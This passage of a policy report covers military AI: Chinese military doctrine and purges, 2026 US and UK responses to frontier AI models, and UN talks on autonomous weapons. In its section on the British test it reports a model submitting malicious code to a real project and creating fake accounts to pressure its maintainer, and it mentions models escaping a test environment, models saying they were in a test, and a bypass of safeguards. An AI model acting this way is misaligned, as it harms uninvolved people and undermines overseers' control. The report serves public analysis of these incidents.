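PLA Daily consistently says that machines may sort data and draft options, but that the human commander makes the final decision and bears the responsibility. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026, for combinations of Chinese keywords. The number of articles that explicitly gave commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

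Much of that increase follows the growth in coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, while the share of them that affirmed the commander's authority rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The counts show how often the newspaper used certain wording. Because it prints nothing without official approval, they are good evidence of the official line but poor evidence of what officers do.

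The Party has its own reasons to favour this position. Software that chooses a target in seconds leaves no time for a political officer, a Party committee or Xi to intervene. But this argument rarely appears in the newspaper. Lim found that operational language outnumbered the language of Party control by more than 20 to one, though he cautions that professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA.

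The Washington Times (2026) describes a Chinese report on future air combat, linked to the Central Military Commission, whose author expects groups of uncrewed aircraft to fight under AI "decision-making and management systems". An American air force think tank that translated the report said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The report is a forecast, and its author may assume that people set the limits, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that commanders always decide.

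Party control may even lead China's leaders to rely more on AI. In a March 2026 article for Foreign Affairs, which Lim summarises, Bresnick and two CSET colleagues argued that these leaders do not fully trust their "weak and inexperienced" officers and may use decision-support systems to compensate. Lim replies that the PLA's newspaper has consistently rejected this idea. His evidence shows that replacing commanders with software would contradict the official line, but Xi could still try it.

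### Purges, corruption and bad news

An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may decide that reporting a failed exercise honestly is too dangerous. If a brigade is 70 per cent ready and each of five headquarters above it raises the figure by four points, the commission would read 90 per cent, although no headquarters had exaggerated by much. Lim argues that software trained on such reports would repeat the error and make it look certain.

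Lim has some official evidence that false reporting is a problem. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules telling units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication in six articles in 2025 and in 24 in the first half of 2026. The newspaper also often discusses the quality of AI training data in technical detail, but Lim found no article suggesting that frightened officers might corrupt the data on which military AI depends.

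That silence could mean that nobody has noticed the link, or that editors cannot print criticism of Xi's purges. The second seems more likely in a censored press, but Lim is right that in either case the PLA cannot openly debate a remedy.

Lim expects the damage to be worst in decision-support tools that use readiness, supply and personnel reports, and much smaller in software that learns from radar or camera data. But a camera-based system still has to pass tests that people run and report on, and an officer who inflates a readiness figure could also inflate a test score.

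Corruption in purchasing could do similar harm if a bribed official accepts a system that does not work. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had run the PLA's equipment purchasing until 2022, for bribery and other offences. The purges have since spread to the defence industry and military research bodies, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026). But no public case of a corrupt AI purchase or a faked AI test is well documented, so the link to AI is an inference from how the PLA buys and reports on other things.

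The purges might also help. According to Andrew Erickson (2026), the Pentagon judged in its latest report on China that removing leaders had immediately reduced readiness and disrupted continuity but might eventually produce a more disciplined and capable force. Replacing corrupt procurement officials would improve testing if their successors felt safe reporting failures.

### The AI law and the Qiushi essay

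China has no single national AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive one, with safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency had also promised in July to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that officials would review the rules regularly, let companies experiment under supervision, and expect developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws.

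None of these accounts mentions the armed forces. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and Data Security Law of 2021 leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, and an AI law may well do the same. A company might then have to disclose a flaw in its civilian model, while a PLA unit that found the same flaw would answer only to its superiors.

Two weeks after the announcement, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a blunter warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. An abridged web version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), repeated the passage on 27 November.

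A 2024 safety framework issued under China's civilian internet regulator had already said that future AI might copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control, a phrase China also used in its account of his November talks with Trump.

Qing Yuan discusses several risks of military AI: faster deployment of autonomous platforms, command systems that shorten the time for decisions, misjudgements that could escalate a conflict, and unclear responsibility for war crimes. But the essay never mentions the PLA. It treats these as global problems and blames unnamed countries for turning AI into a security weapon. It proposes that governments start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay is good evidence that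 the Party takes loss of control seriously, but it is not evidence of whether Chinese commanders must do anything differently.

### Caution or a race to field

Analysts who expect the PLA to be cautious about AI can cite its own specialists. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports that many of the experts in Bresnick's sample feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of decision-support systems, and doubts that it has enough skilled staff.

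Analysts who expect a race look at what the PLA is trying to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. According to Lim's summary, the PLA is building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. Senior PLA officers have presented AI as a chance to overtake the United States. Most of the specialists Bresnick studied thought the Americans were ahead, while many American officials fear China will pass them. Each side can therefore point to the other to argue, as Hegseth has, that moving slowly is the greater risk.

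Bresnick contributed to both bodies of evidence, and they are compatible. Journal articles show what specialists doubt and requests for proposals show what units want, but neither shows which systems work. Wang and colleagues found reports of AI in logistics, education and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Their sources end in July 2025, and secrecy would hide the most important systems. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, and that AI-enabled battlefield command is a distant prospect.

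The PLA is probably adopting AI faster for drones, image recognition and logistics than for advising commanders. A program that recommends a campaign plan might threaten a commander's authority in a way that a drone that recognises ships does not. This caution would not prevent every serious error. People formally approved the targets at Minab and in Gaza, and a Chinese officer with the final say could approve a bad recommendation just as quickly.

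The public learned about those cases largely because officials and intelligence officers talked to journalists. A PLA officer who did the same would take a far greater risk, so a similar failure in China could stay hidden from outsiders and perhaps from Xi.

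## Civil AI models with military uses: the government response in 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI models, for ordinary customers such as programmers, banks and hospitals. Some of these models can also help spies or criminals break into computers, so defence ministries and intelligence agencies have to worry about products they did not order and do not own. Company staff usually learn what a new model can do before officials do. American and British officials had to deal with the consequences three times in 2026.

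### Why civil models became a defence matter

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control of the computer. Defenders and attackers both look for them by reading the code, picking out a suspicious passage and writing a short program, called an exploit, to confirm that the weakness is real. Defenders then repair the code, while attackers use the exploit. An AI model that is good at finding and confirming weaknesses therefore helps both groups.

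Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found, The CyberWire reported. Mozilla thought that human experts could have found all of them with more time. It argued that making flaws easier to find favours defenders in the long run, because attackers depend on rare flaws that take months to find. That is plausible for a company with engineers ready to repair its software, but a rural hospital running old programs faces attackers' new tools without such staff.

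Hacking is only one example. In *Civilian AI Is Already Being Misused by the Bad Guys* (2022), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office discussed a drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours after its makers deliberately set it to look for them. They wanted AI researchers to think harder about how others could divert civilian work. Their advice suits a laboratory that can foresee the misuse, but developers of general-purpose models often discover an ability only after training.

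The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up". Companies shared information voluntarily, and CNAS expected this to become inadequate as they had more to lose from being open. It also said that companies lacked the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage the risks of advanced AI alone.

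### Mythos Preview and the voluntary order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The group found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. No federal law required Anthropic to hold the model back, so the public depended on the company's judgement. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and cyber defence agency, reportedly used Mythos, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March.

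The government already had some staff testing AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the arrangement, and CPO Magazine reports further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI concentrates its tests on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agreements gave CAISI access to models but no power to stop their release.

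Mythos changed the politics of AI. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos." The White House drafted an executive order on reviewing models before release and invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing in May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, until recently the president's adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and give China the lead.

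Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House had first cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer may then give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

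Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies once released six models in three months. At that pace, testers would have been reviewing six models at once under a 90-day review. A 30-day review reduces that to two but gives testers a third of the time for each.

### The letter of 12 June

Trump's Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days after he signed an order whose section on frontier models said it did not create one. That disclaimer applied only to that section, so officials could still use other laws.

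On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

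The letter was based on a new interpretation of the law. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

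The evidence for an emergency looks weak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including rivals' models, could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts could have examined the problem before Commerce acted.

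Officials can fairly reply that they had to decide with incomplete information about a model already in public use. A real failure of Fable's safeguards might have done more damage in a weekend than the shutdown did in nearly three weeks. That argument supports a short suspension while testers investigate, but it hardly justifies locking out allies and staff on grounds that Anthropic says the letter did not specify.

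OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request, according to DW. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. No published order compelled it to comply, but officials had recently used a legal power against a rival, whose product disappeared, so OpenAI had good reason to agree beyond goodwill.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline. The White House had not published the document, the measures or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the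 secrecy, which it said could hide manipulation and corruption. The allegation does not establish that anyone has abused the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch the NSA's mistakes, because the agency both sets the standard and judges models against it. It also objects that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, to assess the tests. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do well, or badly, on a published test. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners carries much less risk, and those partners get a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one.

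### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology ministry and has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body. It works by agreement with developers and does not license their products. According to Anthropic, the institute helped look for holes in Fable's safeguards before launch. In July 2026, while the institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no harm resulted.

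The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Testers turn safeguards off because filters hide what a model could do for someone who removed them, and they allow internet access because realistic tasks may need online tools. Together, these choices left little to prevent a misjudged action from affecting a stranger's project. The institute could have confined the model to a list of approved addresses or to a copy of the websites it needed.

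The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said that such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it separately. Clearer instructions alone would therefore probably not have prevented the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

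Responsibility fell on two organisations. The institute controlled the conditions of the test, and Anthropic had trained the model and later called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer bore the risk but had no control. Criminal law would be hard to apply, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent or recklessness in a person. The institute published an incident report on 4 August and the fuller study two months later, while the Pentagon has published nothing on Minab in nine months. Still, the public account of the test comes mainly from the institute and Anthropic, whose reputations were at stake.

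Other tests had gone wrong that summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, observe that the disclosures varied greatly in detail and rigour. They also ask what instructions the testers gave the models. Without the exact wording, an outsider can't tell whether a model broke its limits or followed a careless order.

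On 16 October, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI helped to write them under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance advises developers to restrict an agent's network access to approved addresses, assume it will find any gap, and begin only when their leaders accept the risk. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits.

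This advice addresses the weak points of the July test quite directly, but companies do not have to follow it and it has no force over a British institute. The definition also depends on what the operator instructed, so it will be hard to apply unless testers publish or at least keep their prompts.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut can read what the encryption protects, from bank transfers to military messages, including messages they recorded years earlier. Engineers are already replacing the most vulnerable methods with "post-quantum" ones, which should also withstand future quantum computers.

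Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for such tools to appear, because engineers were still choosing the new standards and could drop a weak one.

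On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of findings that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the agency called the threat significant. In a second, joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, it said there was no immediate and widespread danger yet.

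The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, describes a softer request that would let small, tightly defined teams continue in close coordination with the agency. It also cites Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Two governments have therefore vouched for the finding, but neither has described it.

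OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that researchers at each company separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that they are also building safeguards to stop their models from attacking encryption, and will move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027. They announced no pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*.

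None of these reports mentions a legal order. The NSA can set rules for the government's national security systems, but it normally has no authority over a private company's mathematics, so it had to ask for cooperation. It did the same in the early 1980s, when many American cryptographers voluntarily sent the agency their papers before publishing them. In 2026 the companies appear to have accepted the secrecy but declined to stop work.

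The NSA has employed large numbers of mathematicians for decades, so it has the relevant expertise, but it also has a conflict of interest. It protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that stays secret may be useful to it. The companies have interests too, because striking discoveries advertise their models. They are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government.

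The companies' argument about adversaries is strong but incomplete. If foreign laboratories are only months behind, a pause would gain only months, while officials in the United States and Britain have planned for the move to post-quantum encryption to last until the start of 2031. Finding the flaws early gives everyone a reason to make that move faster. But the argument justifies research in general more than large teams, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack each additional person who knows the method. If the reports are right, the NSA's softer terms would have allowed the research and limited that risk.

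### Who can assess the models

CNAS had recommended in 2025 that the government fund CAISI properly, make it the lead agency for AI risks and write contingency plans for emergencies. It also recommended a plan for compulsory testing in case companies stopped cooperating. The June letter shows what can happen without such preparation. Commerce used the power it already had, and CAISI's judgement of the safeguards became public only when Anthropic reported it.

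CAISSI still relies on outsiders for some of its tools. It announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and the first benchmark from it came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they often answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. It rightly kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. But Scale also does business with AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. Its testing therefore needs an independent check like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed for the NSA.

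Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, provides the most direct evidence of what practitioners think. Of its 111 respondents, 87 per cent work or have worked for the US government, and their median government service was ten years. Few of the AI specialists on Saeri's panel, by contrast, listed a government employer. The IST respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

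| What the respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries is among the top three AI threats to national security | 72% |
| Automated disinformation is among the top three | 51% |
| AI will increase the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% |
| AI roughly matching human abilities will exist by 2032 | 63% |
| AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of operating outside human control within ten years | 87% |
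| Their own estimate of catastrophe risk is at or above the level they find acceptable | 61% of those who answered both questions |

The median estimate for AI operating outside human control was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, indicating that the group had no shared estimate. Respondents agreed more about institutions. They identified the main gaps in defence as speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination, and agreed that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI. They also saw no mechanism for acting on a warning that AI was escaping control. When asked whether operators could stop and restore an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible.

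IST sought out people with relevant experience instead of drawing a random sample, and even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points around the 72 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey, and people who agreed to answer 70 questions about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. These limits matter most for the forecasts of catastrophe. Officials know their own agencies, so their view that the government cannot test AI independently deserves more weight, and CNAS reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the first escape, so the summer's incidents cannot explain the respondents' pessimism.

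### The case against heavy state control

Giving governments more power over civil models could weaken the defence it is meant to strengthen. On 22 June the cyber agency heads of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly called for swift action against AI-enabled threats, according to the NSA's list of announcements. Washington's licence requirement still covered citizens of the other four countries that day. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, highlights a complaint that Canadians could not use the American models while loopholes still let the chips used to make them reach China. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). AI companies benefit from this warning because they sell defensive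 tools, but Mozilla's repairs show that the tools can work.

State control also concentrates power. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that officials who help to select trusted partners can favour some companies over others. A classified threshold makes their choices hard to contest. The same administration had tried to drive Anthropic out of government business over its limits on military use, so officials could plausibly use safety powers to retaliate against companies.

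A government without expertise may also use its powers badly. If Anthropic's tests are right, Commerce restricted a model over a technique that revealed only abilities that weaker competing models also have. A licensing office with too few testers would face that problem with every release, and could end up approving models without examining them or delaying them all.

These objections are stronger as arguments against a broad licensing system than as a defence of the voluntary one. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without a settled process a crisis would produce indiscriminate, panicked regulation, and Commerce sent its letter 17 days later. The government exerted control despite the voluntary system, through that letter, a request to OpenAI and a request from the NSA. Only the letter gave anyone a clear decision to challenge in court.

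Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Large developers can often bear the cost of regulation better than small rivals, so Anthropic has a stake in the outcome. A narrow law could still answer many of the objections to such a power. It could limit review to models above a tested threshold, set a deadline, and require officials to give written reasons that a judge can examine. It would also have to fund testers, because a 30-day review would offer no protection if the testers were still examining the previous model.

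## International rules for military AI

A national law on AI binds only one country, and officials who oppose strict limits usually argue that rivals will ignore them. An agreement that also bound those rivals would remove much of that objection. Governments have pursued one through treaty talks in Geneva, summits and voluntary declarations, and statements between the United States and China. After twelve years, they still have no binding rule specifically for military AI.

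### The Geneva talks

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and booby traps through separate protocols. Its 128 parties can add new protocols, and they have discussed autonomous weapon systems since 2014, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts. Some of these weapons are old, such as warship guns that fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. As Human Rights Watch (2024) explains, armed forces limited the targets, area and running time of the older systems, and campaigners fear that AI will lead them to drop those limits.

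For years the parties argued about whether to write any rules. *Killer Robots* (2021), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, counted 40 countries that wanted new law that year and blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The parties settled for ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals". The United States had suggested spending two years on a code of conduct, but the suggestion found little support.

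In 2023 governments gave the experts a more useful task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a document from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a statement with no legal force, so governments that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding anything. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. At its second session in 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a draft that combined states' proposals, and delegates revised it until the last session in 2026.

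The experts adopted the result by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch called it "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. States had agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, although British ministers had refused in 2024 to adopt one for themselves. They also agreed that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement, and that users must be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect.

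Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed these points but reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reliability and traceability are among the Pentagon's own 2020 principles. Earlier drafts covered all international law, but the final version refers only to the law of armed conflict. This leaves out human rights law, which governs police forces as well as armies.

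### How a few states can block a text

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody formally objects. By September 2026, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership, which would be enough to win a simple vote. Under consensus, they needed the consent of every government they hoped to restrain, and dissenters could keep asking for changes until the last evening. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The Associated Press concluded in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV, that any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

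In *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block proposals for a treaty. A state can also obstruct the talks through procedural disputes. In November 2024, Russia refused to adopt the rules of procedure at the annual meeting, and the dispute took up much of a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the parties finished the next annual meeting in 31 minutes by skipping the general debate.

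Russia's delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war does. That is possible, since a machine that recognises a tank more reliably than a frightened soldier could spare lives, but no government has published evidence that its autonomous weapons do this in combat. If each state decides for itself what human control means, two states can agree to the same wording and permit quite different weapons.

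Consensus also has advantages. Britain's delegate called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and it does bring together the states that build these weapons and the states that fear them. A rule that Russia and the United States accepted would have more effect than one they ignored. In 1995 the parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them widely. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers, whereas few now think they can do without drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

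### The compromise of 21 November 2026

The parties met for their review conference from 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

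| Government or organisation | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating a treaty now |
| United States | Discuss optional guidelines for five years |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; keep talking within the CCW |
| Britain | Build on the September text and preserve the consensus |
| China | Find a next step that everyone can accept |
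| ICRC | Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed directly at people; restrict the rest |

Delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons announced a compromise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

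Campaigners called the 2026 agreement a "watered-down mandate" and a "nothing burger", but it goes further than the earlier mandates. The parties agreed in 2021 to consider possible measures, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to produce the instrument itself by a fixed date. However, they postponed the main dispute, over the instrument's legal force, to a meeting where the same governments can object again. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues.

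States that want a treaty could write one outside the Geneva talks. They did so for landmines and cluster munitions, where no government could veto the text, but the largest military powers did not join. States could also use the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024, 166 states supported its resolution on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes for the next one. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a text that, according to the ICRC, calls for negotiations. A vote for a resolution with no legal force commits a government to little, which may be why far fewer states pressed for negotiations in Geneva.

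### Summits and declarations

Even a strong Geneva treaty would not cover Maven or Lavender, because people approve the targets that those programs help to find. Voluntary agreements cover a much wider range of military AI. The best known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, compared support for the first two outcome documents with support for the third. The last figure in the table comes from *A Coruña Declaration*, the official list from the Foreign Ministry of Spain, the host country.

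| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, 35 signed the declaration on the day. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, the Dutch defence minister said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would like restraint but fears being the only one to practise it. Delegates also blamed tension between Washington and its European allies for some countries' reluctance to sign. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before. The declaration lists 20 principles, including human responsibility, testing and training. It also encourages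 states to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", which gives ministries wide discretion to withhold it.

States may refuse to sign for reasons other than wanting freer use of AI. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, which proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva, are also missing from Spain's list. During UNIDIR's regional consultations in 2025, many states said they would rather deal with one another in the UN than through outside initiatives.

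In a parallel effort, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing governments say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems rigorously and train staff against automation bias. The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before other states endorsed the declaration.

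The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy creates no body to hear complaints. The United States had already promised rigorous testing when the Pentagon halved its independent testing office in 2025. No endorsing state had a procedure for asking whether the cut was compatible with that promise.

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. States affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Like the REAIM documents, the resolution is not binding.

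### What Washington and Beijing have said

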